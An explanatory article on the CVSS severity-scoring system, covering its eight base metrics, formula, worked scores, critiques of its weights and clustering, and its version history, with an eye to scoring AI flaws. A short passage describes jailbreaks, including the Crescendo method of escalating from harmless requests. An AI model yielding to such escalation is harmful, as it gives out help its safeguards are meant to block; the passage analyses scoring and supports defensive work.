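# Criticisms of CVSS severity scores and what they imply for scoring AI vulnerabilities and incidents

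## How CVSS turns a software flaw into a number

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a free public method for rating the severity of a weakness in software, hardware or firmware from 0 to 10. A rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about the weakness, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a number. Security teams use these numbers to decide what to repair first, and some rules set requirements based on them. For instance, FIRST, the US non-profit that owns and maintains CVSS, says in its *User Guide* (2019) that merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher. Researchers and companies now propose similar scores for weaknesses in AI systems, tricks that get past an AI model's safeguards, and accidents in which AI played a part, so the old arguments about CVSS are relevant to AI too.

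### Who names a flaw and who scores it

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. For example, a web server has a vulnerability if it answers a certain malformed request by sending back the administrator's password. A disclosed vulnerability usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier such as CVE-2023-30063 that lets vendors, customers and makers of scanning tools be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities issue these identifiers, each within a defined scope that is typically its own products (Vectra AI, *CVE explained*). The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reports that there were more than 500 of these authorities by May 2026.

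FIRST writes the CVSS rules and leaves the scoring to others. The score usually comes from the organisation that maintains the vulnerable product, or from a third party acting for it. For years, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, also aimed to analyse every CVE and add its own severity score, even where the submitter had already given one. NIST ended that practice in April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and now rescores such CVEs only in special cases or on request (NIST, 2026). The NVD had already fallen behind, with a backlog that NIST dates to early 2024. *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* (Poleg, 2026) shows that the NVD had rated over 90% of newly published CVEs in early 2024 and about an eighth by mid-2026. Most records still have a score, but it comes from whoever reported the flaw, often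 the company whose product has it.

### The eight metrics

Most of the published criticism of CVSS concerns version 3.1, which FIRST released in June 2019. Its eight questions, called base metrics, cover only the properties of a vulnerability that do not change over time or from one user to the next. The answers produce the CVSS base score. The constants in the table come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

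| Base metric | What the rater decides | Choices and their constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
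| User Interaction | Whether some other person has to take part | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (no constant; the choice selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker obtains | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
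| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the service down | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

Some of the choices have meanings that a newcomer would not guess. A malicious document that arrives by email counts as Local, because the flaw is in the program that opens the file, not in anything that listens to the network. An attack can count as Network even if it works only from inside a company's intranet. High complexity means that the attacker must first put in some measurable effort, such as gathering secrets about the target or winning a race between two processes, but FIRST doesn't specify how much. Raters must also assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences well.

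Scope is the hardest of the eight metrics. It depends on what FIRST calls a security authority, a mechanism that controls who may reach which resources. Operating systems and sandboxes (sealed-off areas for running untrusted code) are examples. Scope is Changed when a flaw in a component under one authority does damage to a component under another. A clear case is a flaw that lets a program inside a virtual machine delete files on the host computer. A flaw that only crashes a web server leaves Scope Unchanged, however many people lose the service, because users do not count as components.

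For the last three metrics, the rater considers only what the attacker gains through the exploit. If an attacker could already read a file and the exploit also lets them write to it, the rater counts only a loss of integrity. A loss can be rated High without being total. For example, the theft of a single administrator password qualifies because the consequence is direct and serious.

Raters publish their answers as a vector, an abbreviated list in which, for example, AV:N means "Attack Vector: Network". FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, so that others can redo the calculation.

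### The formula

The calculation has two halves, one for impact and one for exploitability, and the base score is roughly their sum. Impact begins with an intermediate quantity, the Impact Sub-Score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

If Scope is Unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS.

If Scope is Changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵.

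The exploitability half multiplies the constants of the first four metrics:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

If Impact comes out at zero or below, the base score is 0. Otherwise the two halves go together, with a ceiling of 10:

If Scope is Unchanged, Base score = Roundup(the smaller of Impact + Exploitability and 10).

If Scope is Changed, Base score = Roundup(the smaller of 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) and 10).

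Roundup rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0. FIRST's working group fitted constants like 6.42 and 8.22 so that the scores would come close to a severity ranking it had already agreed on, and the constants have no meaning of their own.

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user. The flaw's Scope is Unchanged, and it causes a High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its vector starts with AV:N for the network and ends with A:H for the High loss of availability. The impact sub-score is calculated as follows.

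ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 1 − 0.0852 = 0.9148

Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

Then the exploitability half:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, and Roundup makes it 9.8.

For a flaw with Scope Unchanged, impact can contribute up to 5.87 points and exploitability up to 3.89. Each additional High loss adds less to the impact score. A High loss of confidentiality alone gives 3.60, adding a High loss of integrity brings it to 5.18, and a High loss of availability adds only the last 0.70. The formula is compensatory, meaning that a high value in one half can make up for a low value in the other, because the two are added. A flaw that causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability still scores 6.0 even if exploiting it requires physical access, administrator's rights, a cooperative user and conditions outside the attacker's control.

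Changing only Scope in the 9.8 example raises Impact to 6.05. The sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08, is then 10.73, which is capped at 10.0. The fifteenth-power term subtracts about 0.6 from Impact here, but less than 0.001 for a flaw that causes only a High loss of confidentiality.

FIRST also names ranges of scores. A flaw that scores zero is rated None, and anything above zero but below 4.0 is Low. Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

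The severity names are optional, but changing a single answer can move a flaw from one to the next. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/16/2026* (2026) includes a table comparing outside raters' choices with NIST's. For one flaw in the table, CVE-2019-25716, the security firm VulnCheck and NIST gave the same answer to seven of the eight questions. They differed on the Attack Vector, where VulnCheck chose Adjacent and NIST chose Network. The formula gives 6.5, a Medium, for VulnCheck's answers and 7.5, a High, for NIST's.

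A CVSS score depends as much on how far the rater follows a flaw's consequences as on the arithmetic. FIRST works through two flaws that both reveal the administrator's password. In the first, a remote attacker gets the password from a web server. The rater should count only the loss of confidentiality, since nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a place to log in, and the flaw scores 7.5. In the second, a user already on the machine gets the password and can log in with it, so the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High. That flaw scores 7.8 (7.71 before CVSS rounds it up), slightly more than the first, even though the first is open to the whole internet and the second only to people with an account. The rule is defensible, since raters who were free to imagine every later step of an attack could push almost any flaw to the top of the scale.

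### Adjusting the score for threat and setting

Two optional groups of metrics adjust the base score. The threat metrics, which version 3.1 calls Temporal, cover what changes over time: whether working exploit code is available (Exploit Code Maturity), whether a fix exists (Remediation Level) and how well confirmed the report is (Report Confidence). In version 3.1, each is a multiplier of at most 1, so it can lower a score but not raise it. If nobody has written an exploit for the 9.8 flaw and the vendor has issued an official patch, the score becomes 9.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, which rounds up to 8.5.

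The environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. In three of them, the Security Requirements, the organisation rates how much it depends on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected machine. Each rating multiplies the matching impact constant by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The other environmental metrics let the organisation override any of the eight base answers. Suppose the vulnerable service normally runs with full administrator's rights, but one company runs it with limited rights. That company could reduce all three losses from High to Low, which would lower its score for the flaw from 9.8 to 7.3.

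FIRST recommends both adjustments, but the user has to do much of the work. The NVD assesses only base metrics. Wixey observes in *Prioritizing patching*, a review of CVSS for the security firm Sophos, that under version 3.1, threat metrics seldom appear in the databases and feeds that most organisations rely on. People who refer to "the CVSS score" nearly always mean the base score.

Version 4.0, released in late 2023, drops Scope and replaces the formula with a lookup table. Adoption has been slow. Garrity (2025), in *Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About*, found that 25.9% of the 43,002 CVEs published in 2025 up to about mid-December had a version 4.0 score. A single database, VulDB, had published nearly half of those. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each scored more than 7,000 CVEs without using version 4.0, and other large scorers, including Microsoft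 and Red Hat, had not adopted it either. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, though his counts are based on public records. The NVD's website now displays version 4.0 scores supplied by its own analysts or outside contributors, so the share may have risen since.

### Severity, risk and the things that people score

Severity means how bad the technical consequences would be if someone exploited a flaw. Risk combines severity with how likely exploitation is and how much it would harm a particular party. A very severe flaw may pose almost no risk if hardly anyone runs the program. FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. However, the base score doesn't separate the two completely, because up to 3.89 of its points reflect how easy an attack is. Many easy attacks never happen, so ease is not the same as likelihood. But the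 specification justifies the high value for Network on the grounds that more people could attack from a distance, and the number of potential attackers affects how likely an attack is.

People now also want to score things other than software flaws. A software flaw is a vulnerability in the sense above, a standing weakness, and its score describes harm that might follow.

A jailbreak gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. One method, Crescendo, starts with harmless requests and escalates step by step. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that jailbreaks do not fit easily among technical vulnerabilities, because they manipulate the model's behaviour and need not cause a data breach or an outage. If a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions but exposes no protected data,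 alters no files and interrupts no service, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated None, so Impact is zero and the base score is 0.0. A rater could avoid this by counting the model's output as a loss of integrity, but that stretches a definition written with stored data in mind.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Someone scoring an incident judges an event that happened, while a CVSS rater has to imagine a reasonable worst case. A flaw or a jailbreak may lead to an incident, but an incident can also happen without either. For example, a chatbot could tell a patient the wrong dose with no attacker involved.

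Critics of CVSS say that FIRST has never adequately explained its choice of weights, and that the scores bunch together, so very different flaws get the same number. They also say that trained raters disagree about the answers for the same flaw, and so about its score. Finally, they say that organisations treat a measure of severity as a measure of risk and spend their effort on the wrong repairs.

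## What analysis of the formula shows: weights, clustering and arithmetic on ranks

Jonathan Spring, Eric Hatleback, Allen Householder, Art Manion and Deana Shick argue in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021) that the CVSS formula does arithmetic on things that are not quantities. All five were from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and had made much of the same argument in a 2018 white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*. Manion also sat on the FIRST working group that maintains CVSS. He told TechTarget, in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, that the group had not recorded well how the formula was made, even for its own use.

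A rater answers in ordered categories, such as None, Low and High. FIRST assigns each category a number, for example 0.22 for a Low loss of confidentiality, and gives no reason for the choice. The formula then adds and multiplies these numbers, although neither operation has a defined meaning for ordered categories.

### Why ranks cannot be added

On an ordinal scale, the values have an order but no fixed distance between them. Lecture slides from Colorado State University give the example of low, middle and high income. These labels show that a high income exceeds a middle one, but not by how much. Numbering the labels 1, 2 and 3 records the order correctly, and so does numbering them 1, 2 and 50.

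A calculation on an ordinal scale is meaningful only if its result holds under every numbering that keeps the categories in order. Comparisons meet this condition, but sums do not. If low, middle and high incomes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, two middle incomes add up to the same total as a low one and a high one. If they are numbered 1, 2 and 50, the low and high pair has a much larger total, even though nobody's income has changed. Spring and colleagues liken the CVSS formula to the claim that "faster + fastest = 6".

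The formula also fixes the relative weights of answers to unrelated questions. In version 3.1, an Adjacent attack, Low privileges (if Scope is Unchanged) and Required user interaction each have a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the worst answer to each question. Exploitability therefore falls by the same 27% whether the attacker needs to be on the victim's local network, have an ordinary account or trick somebody into clicking on something. These may be equal obstacles, but the specification offers no evidence that they are.

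The 2018 paper calls for evidence, empirical or theoretical, that the formula as a whole works. It does not dispute individual weights, such as whether low complexity should count for 0.77 or 0.81. It argues that FIRST should supply the evidence because the formula breaks the ordinary rules for ranked data.

### What happens when one weight moves

Two example flaws illustrate how much this matters in practice. Both have Scope Unchanged and low attack complexity, and neither requires help from a user. An attacker can exploit the first over a network without an account, causing a Low loss of confidentiality and a Low loss of integrity. The second requires an ordinary account on the machine itself and causes only a High loss of confidentiality.

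Remote flaw: Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78²) = 2.51, and Exploitability = 3.89. The score is 6.5.

A local flaw with an Impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and an Exploitability of 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83 scores 5.5, because CVSS adds the two and rounds up to one decimal place.

If the constant for a Low loss were lowered from 0.22 to 0.10, the remote flaw's Impact would fall to 6.42 × (1 − 0.90²) = 1.22, and its score to 5.2. The local flaw involves no Low losses, so its score would stay at 5.5 and it would now rank above the remote flaw.

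The new constant is consistent with the raters' answers, since Low still lies between None (0) and High (0.56). The order of the two flaws flips once the constant drops below about 0.13, so it depends on the spacing between categories, which the ratings don't specify. Both vectors occur in real data. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) list 156 CVEs with the remote vector and 1,119 with the local one in the NVD in January 2021, in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*.

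Some comparisons avoid this problem. If Scope is Unchanged for two flaws and one is at least as bad as the other on every other question, it will score at least as high under any weights that keep the categories in order. The 1,248 vectors with Scope Unchanged and some loss form 778,128 pairs, and one vector is at least as bad as the other on all seven remaining questions in only about 13% of them. In the other 87%, each flaw is worse in some respect, so the order of the categories doesn't determine which is worse overall.

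### Whether the formula can still rank flaws

The best reply to Spring and colleagues comes from Mell and colleagues, writing for NIST, with Spring as a co-author. They agree that arithmetic on ranks is invalid in most cases and that FIRST's process was opaque, but they say the arithmetic is acceptable as long as people use the scores only to put vectors in order. On this view, the formula should be judged by how well it ranks vectors.

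This is a fair answer to the strictest form of the objection. A ranking doesn't require distances between ranks, and if experts can say which of two unlike flaws is worse, the constants only have to reproduce their judgments. For the 66 most common vectors, each official score was within 0.4 points of its counterpart in a set of scores that fully agreed with the pooled rankings of twelve of the system's maintainers. Both flaws in the example above are among those 66, and their scores are a full point apart, so the pooled ranking can't have put the local flaw first. The reversal shows how much depends on an unexplained constant, but not that FIRST picked a bad one. Mell and colleagues did not test the other 2,430 vectors that cause some loss, and they found no formal evaluation in FIRST's specification either.

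The reply also doesn't justify everything people do with the scores. A cut-off such as "fix everything at 7.0 or above" is fine because it uses only the order of the scores. Averaging is not, because it also depends on the distances between them. If one server has flaws scoring 9.8 and 4.2, its average is 7.0, so a server with two flaws at 7.2 looks worse. Stretching the top of the scale a little would keep the scores in the same order but could make the first server look worse instead.

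FIRST's own threat adjustment also treats scores as more than ranks, because it multiplies them. A flaw with a base score of 8.1 and no known exploit drops to 7.4 (8.1 × 0.91, rounded up), below a 7.5 flaw that attackers can already exploit with ready-made code. If FIRST had chosen 0.95 instead of 0.91, the first flaw would score 7.7 and rank above the second. Mell and colleagues studied only base scores, so their defence doesn't cover this adjustment.

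One objection to the decimals is based on a misreading of FIRST's specification. CERT/CC, the Software Engineering Institute's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities, later designed a method that avoids numbers. As one reason for this, CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* states that CVSS scores are accurate to within 0.5 points, so that an 8.9 is "really" 60% High and 40% Critical. The 0.5 comes from a comparison in the specification. FIRST's experts first assigned a severity level to each vector in a sample, and 0.5 is the furthest that any of those vectors' scores fell outside the range for its level. Mell and colleagues warn explicitly against reading it as a margin of error around every score. A score of 8.9 may well be uncertain, mostly because raters disagree about the answers, but the 0.5 figure can't be used to calculate the odds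 that it is High or Critical.

### Where the scores bunch together

The eight questions allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 different vectors. A scale from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1 has only 101 values, so ties are unavoidable. The 96 vectors with no loss all score 0.0, and the next lowest score is 1.6, so version 3.1 uses at most 86 of those values.

The formula spreads the 2,592 possible vectors unevenly across the severity ratings. It rates 416 as Low, 1,464 as Medium, 555 as High and 61 as Critical, so more than half are Medium and only 2.4% are Critical. The number of vectors that produce each score also varies widely. For example, 47 vectors score 7.5 and only one scores 9.8.

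All this describes what the formula could produce if every combination of answers were equally common. Real flaws are nothing like that. In January 2021, the NVD held 73,446 CVEs with version 3.1 scores, and just 66 vectors accounted for 90% of them. Adding up Mell and colleagues' counts for those 66 gives the four most crowded scores:

| Score | Vectors that lead to it | CVEs in January 2021 | Share of all CVEs |
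|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 1 | 9,979 | 13.6% |
| 7.5 | 47 | 9,599 | 13.1% |
| 7.8 | 12 | 8,356 | 11.4% |
| 8.8 | 11 | 7,909 | 10.8% |

The true counts for 7.5, 7.8 and 8.8 may be slightly higher, because the list leaves out rarer vectors. Four scores, including these three, accounted for about 49% of all CVEs, though only 71 of the 2,592 vectors produce them.

Raters' answers account for roughly two thirds of the clustering at the four most common scores, and the formula accounts for the rest. The four most common vectors covered 33% of CVEs, so even a formula that gave each vector its own score would have left a third of CVEs on four scores. The version 3.1 formula raises that share to 49% by giving some different vectors the same score. Almost 10,000 CVEs scored 9.8 because raters had given identical answers for all of them, and any formula based on those answers would have scored them the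 same.

The repeated constant of 0.62 explains much of the merging. A remote flaw that gives an attacker full control scores 8.8 if a user has to click on something (4,434 CVEs) or if the attacker instead needs an ordinary account (2,847 CVEs). The score is also 8.8 if the attacker has to be on the same local network (440 CVEs). The repeated constant also gives two large groups of local flaws the same score of 7.8. FIRST could separate these groups by changing a few constants, but separating the flaws that score 9.8 would take new questions or finer answers. Clustering is an old complaint, and FIRST's working group, the CVSS-SIG, admitted that version 1 had the problem.

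The latest distribution covers severity bands, not individual scores. Patch Day Alert's *Everything is critical, so nothing is critical* reports that 8.3% of CVEs from 2025 were Critical and 31.1% were High, nearly 19,000 flaws in total. This count is second-hand, so the decimals may be unreliable. Still, the combined 39% is well above the 24% of possible vectors that fall in those two bands. The excess comes from which flaws people report and which answers raters choose. One likely reason is that people often don't bother to get a CVE for a trivial flaw.

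Older figures are higher. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) repeats an estimate that 57% of published vulnerabilities are High or Critical, and Mell and colleagues' counts for January 2021 imply at least 55%. FIRST did not change the version 3.1 formula between 2021 and 2025, so if both sets of figures rest on version 3 scores, the drop from 55% to 39% must reflect a different mix of flaws, different raters or a different way of counting.

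### What gets lost at 7.5

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. Those pieces could include the server's secret keys. Manion (2017), in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, gives its version 3 score as 7.5. The attack is as easy as CVSS allows, but it causes only one High loss, of confidentiality:

Base score = Roundup(3.60 + 3.89) = 7.5

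A flaw that lets a stranger crash the same server affects only availability, where the loss is High. The constant for that is also 0.56, so the flaw also scores 7.5, even though the two flaws call for very different responses. The operator can respond to a crash by restarting the server and installing the fix, but after a leak has to assume that someone may hold the keys, replace them, and worry about whatever an intruder has read in the meantime.

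In January 2021, the NVD held 3,834 CVEs with the crash vector and 3,228 with the leak vector, all scoring 7.5. Another 1,626 that only let a remote attacker tamper with data also scored 7.5, as did 748 that give an attacker full control but have High attack complexity and need a user's help.

In a mailing-list post titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Dave Aitel described the system as a buggy way of squeezing complex qualitative information onto a number line. Information is lost at two steps. The score doesn't show whether a flaw affects confidentiality or availability, but readers can recover that from the vector. Encoding the flaw as a vector permanently removes other details. For example, a High loss of confidentiality could mean the theft of encryption keys or of a customer list, and the vector would be the same for both.

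The formula also limits the score of a flaw that causes only one kind of loss. Even if that loss is rated High, the flaw can't score above 7.5 with Scope Unchanged or 8.6 with Scope Changed. A flaw that only leaks information therefore can't be rated Critical in version 3.1, however sensitive the information is.

Manion raised a related worry in the interview with TechTarget. He said an outage could be the worst possible outcome for a system that controls dangerous machinery, and stolen data a tolerable one, but the equation fixes the weights for everybody. That is true of the base score, but CVSS also lets an organisation change the balance if it does the extra work of setting the Security Requirements. If the operator of such a system rates availability as High and confidentiality as Low, the remote crash rises to 9.3 and the remote leak falls to 5.7.

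### Howland's complaints: mathematics or misuse?

Howland (2023), in *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken*, is more critical. He says that the formula lacks a justification, the specification is inconsistent, and the scores don't correlate with whether attackers exploit a vulnerability. He concludes that CVSS can't measure severity, let alone risk.

One way to sort these complaints is to ask which would still apply if every user followed FIRST's instructions by reading the vector, adjusting the score for threat and environment, and never treating it as a measure of risk. Those complaints are about CVSS itself, and the rest are about how people use it.

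Better education would not supply the formula's missing justification. Even a perfectly informed user would see the remote flaw ranked above the local one because of a 0.22 that nobody has explained. Defenders of CVSS often pass over this. Bruce, a security responder at Intel speaking for himself, answered the 2018 paper by saying that government bodies were treating CVSS as risk and needed educating. Security Boulevard's *Stop Blaming CVSS* (2025) also blames organisations for failing to build the processes that the score requires. Manion agrees that misuse may be the biggest problem.

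Howland argues, as does Infosecurity Magazine's *A Case Against CVSS*, that if CVSS scores measure severity, exploitation should rise with the score, because more severe flaws offer attackers more. He compared version 3 scores with records of which flaws attackers had turned into working attacks, and found no linear relationship. Flaws scoring about 7 had the highest share of such attacks, ahead of those scoring 10. Of the individual metrics, Privileges Required had the strongest correlation with attacks, at only 0.18.

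That inference is weak, because attackers also care about how many people run a program and whether an attack on it works reliably. If the worst flaws happened to be in obscure software, a formula would fail Howland's test even with impeccable weights, and one with arbitrary weights could pass by luck. His result is a good reason not to use the base score as a forecast of attacks, though FIRST never said it was one. The result also casts some doubt on the exploitability half of the formula, since those four metrics are supposed to describe how easy an attack is, and we would expect ease to matter at least somewhat to attackers.

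Papers on patching tend to treat the two kinds of complaint as one. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) cites both Spring and colleagues and Howland as researchers who question using CVSS to set priorities. But someone could accept the ordinal-scale argument and still find the scores useful for sorting a list, or think the formula sound and still refuse to use it to decide what to patch.

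Howland also objects that CVSS is presented as a measure of vulnerabilities but includes Exploit Code Maturity, which describes what attackers have done. The objection is fair, but it concerns only an optional metric that most published scores leave out. His complaint about the environmental metrics is more serious. A large organisation may run the same program in hundreds of different settings, and he argues that it isn't practical to rescore every flaw for each one. This extra work arises only when people follow FIRST's instructions, so it is neither a flaw in the arithmetic nor quite misuse. It is probably a large part of why people don't follow those instructions.

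## Expert judgement and the revisions from version 1 to version 4

The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council commissioned CVSS in 2003. FIRST took it over in 2005 and has revised it four times since. Because there is no independent measure of severity to check the scores against, the designers have asked experts which flaws are worse and adjusted the scoring until it roughly agreed with their answers.

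| Version | What was wrong before | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005) | No common way to rate flaws | One public formula | |
| 2 (2007) | Few high scores, and many flaws on the same score | The formula adds impact and ease of attack instead of multiplying them | The 0 to 10 scale and the three kinds of loss |
| 3.0 (2015) | Raters could not count damage outside the flawed program | Scope, User Interaction and new constants | Addition of the two halves, and equal weight for the three losses |
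| 3.1 (2019) | Unclear definitions | New guidance | All eight base metrics and the base formula |
| 4.0 (2023) | Scope confused people, and most users looked only at the base score | A lookup table replaces the formula, and labels state what a score includes | The scale and the severity bands |

### Version 1 and the experiment at NIST

Version 1 averaged the three losses, then multiplied the average by 10 and by three constants for ease of attack. Every constant was 1 or less, so each obstacle pulled the whole score down. Suppose a flaw let someone with an account on a machine read everything stored there, but not alter or disable anything. The loss of confidentiality was Complete (1), the other two losses were None (0), and the constant for a local attack was 0.7:

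Score = 10 × 0.7 × (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2.3

Steve Christey of MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, looked at real CVEs with one Complete loss and found that they were significant flaws, despite scores as low as this.

In *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, Mell and Scarfone (2007) of NIST tested version 1 by scoring a large set of vulnerabilities. They found the system useful, but with a variety of faults that limited it as a measure of impact. The CVSS-SIG's history of version 2 includes passages from their paper, one of which describes a spike at a score of 7, the score version 1 gave a remote flaw with three Partial losses. Analysts often couldn't tell whether a flaw gave an attacker control of the whole machine or only an ordinary user's access, since that depends on how an administrator installed the program. They seem to have avoided the stronger claim unless they were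 sure of it, so part of the spike would have come from cautious rating rather than from the formula.

Mell and Scarfone also found that version 1 lowered a flaw's score if an exploit was hard to write, even after somebody had written one. High complexity cut the base score by 20%, and the threat adjustment could only lower it further. A flaw exploited by a major worm therefore scored lower if the worm had been hard to write, although the difficulty made no difference to the victims.

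The working group's own criticisms of version 1 included its release without wide peer review and its inconsistent scoring. When several organisations scored the same flaws, the group found that their scores differed partly because some raters assumed that web servers run with full administrator's rights and others assumed limited rights. NIST statisticians who reviewed the formula reported that the scores varied too little, too few were high, and too many different vectors produced the same score.

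### How version 2 got its constants

Version 2 put the two halves together by addition:

Base score = (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176

Each half runs from 0 to about 10, and the score is 0 if there is no loss. The local flaw's score rose from 2.3 under version 1 to 4.9, and the score of the remote flaw with three Partial losses rose from 7.0 to 7.5.

The origin of some of these numbers is publicly documented, which is unusual for CVSS. The 0.6 and 0.4 are rounded versions of the weights that impact and difficulty had, more or less by accident, in version 1 (57% and 43%, judging by how far each could move the score). For the impact half, the group first described which combinations of losses should outrank which, and set target scores for them. James Yen, a NIST statistician, then found the constants for Partial (0.275) and Complete (0.660) by trial and error. These reasons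 show only that the constants reproduce what the group already thought.

The CVSS-SIG agreed that losses of confidentiality and integrity should count somewhat more than loss of availability, which is usually easier to recover from. But every draft in the group's history gives all three losses the same constants, as does the final version 2 formula, and version 3 kept the equal weights.

The group also agreed that whether an attack is local or remote should matter little, and less than whether the attacker has to log in. The first draft followed this rule. Requiring local access took 0.4 points off exploitability, while requiring a login took off about 2. The second draft raised the deduction for local access to 3 points, which broke the rule. By draft 2.5 the formula multiplied instead of subtracting, and in the final version requiring local access cuts exploitability by about 60%, compared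 with 20% for requiring a login. The history lists the new constants without a reason for the reversal.

### Version 3: Scope and higher scores

Cross-site scripting is a common flaw that lets an attacker use a website to run hostile code in its visitors' browsers. Under version 1, some raters scored the harm to the website and others scored the harm to the visitor. Version 2 required raters to score only the harm to the website, which was usually a Partial loss of integrity and gave a score of 4.3. This made raters more consistent, but the scores left out the harm to the visitor, who was the main victim.

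Version 3.0 used the Scope metric to count harm to a website's visitors again. In cross-site scripting, the visitor's browser is under a different security authority from the website, so the rater marks Scope as Changed and counts the losses in the browser. The usual vector for cross-site scripting then scores 6.1. It was the second most common vector in the NVD in January 2021, with 5,572 CVEs.

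Scores also rose because version 3 changed what raters measure a loss against. Under version 2, an attacker who took over an application but not the operating system caused three Partial losses. Version 3 measures the loss against the affected component, so the same attacker causes three High losses, which raises the score for an easy remote attack from 7.5 to 9.8. Heartbleed, the flaw that exposed servers' memory, went from 5.0 to 7.5, though neither kind of flaw had become more dangerous. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* reports that more than half of the 25,000 or so vulnerabilities disclosed in 2022 had High or Critical base scores.

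The formula came from outside mathematicians. According to Mell and colleagues, between 2014 and 2015 members of the working group described real flaws as vectors and sorted them into five levels: Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High and Critical. They then hired the mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vector in the score range for its level. There were only four ranges, so the mathematicians could count a MedLow flaw as correct in either Low or Medium, and a MedHigh flaw in either Medium or High. Even so, they couldn't make every vector fit. FIRST has not published the ratings needed to repeat the exercise.

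Version 3.1 kept the same base formula. FIRST clarified the definitions, stressed that the score measures severity rather than risk, and redefined the rounding step so that different computers would give the same result.

### Testing version 3 against its maintainers

Since nobody outside FIRST could repeat the original fitting, Mell and colleagues ran a new test that others can follow. Their twelve experts were volunteers from the working group's 2021 membership, and all co-authored the report. Nine worked for companies, including Cisco, Microsoft, Dell and Schneider Electric. The others came from NIST, CERT/CC and OWASP, a software security non-profit.

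A program showed each expert two vectors side by side, and the expert judged whether the first was much less severe than the second, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. A sorting method picked the next pair, so nobody had to judge all 2,145 possible pairs of the 66 vectors. The work took 3.5 hours on average. The experts were told to go by personal opinion and ignore the existing scores.

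The researchers then pooled the twelve rankings by vote. For each pair of vectors, they replaced one "more severe" vote and one "less severe" vote with a single "equal" vote. The program started with the pairs on which the experts agreed most and dropped any later judgement that contradicted those it had already accepted, which happened for 130 pairs. This left the 66 vectors on 16 ranks, some with a single vector and one with twelve.

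The experts ranked the vectors but did not score them, so the researchers could not compare two sets of scores directly. They looked instead for the smallest changes to the official scores that would make them match the pooled ranking. Vectors on the same rank had to share a score, a higher rank had to have a higher score, and "much more severe" required a wider gap. To find the average error, the program gave each rank the median official score of its vectors and changed it only when needed to meet these conditions. To find the largest error, it started from the midpoint between each rank's highest and lowest official scores.

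The official scores needed to move by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. For 65 of the 66 vectors, the official and adjusted scores fell in the same severity band. The exception was a flaw that gives full control to an attacker who is on the local network and already has administrator rights. The adjustment raised its official score of 6.8 (Medium) to 7.2 (High). The result didn't depend heavily on any one expert. When each of the twelve was left out in turn, the average error stayed at 0.13, though the largest error rose to 0.52 on average.

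This is strong evidence that the formula does what its designers wanted. The 66 official scores cover more than six points of the scale, so a formula that ranked flaws arbitrarily would have missed by far more than 0.4. Critics can still point out that nobody has justified 0.62 or the fifteenth power, but on the vectors that make up 90% of CVEs, those choices do not move scores far from the maintainers' judgement. A critic who thinks the rankings are wrong now has to argue that the maintainers misjudge severity.

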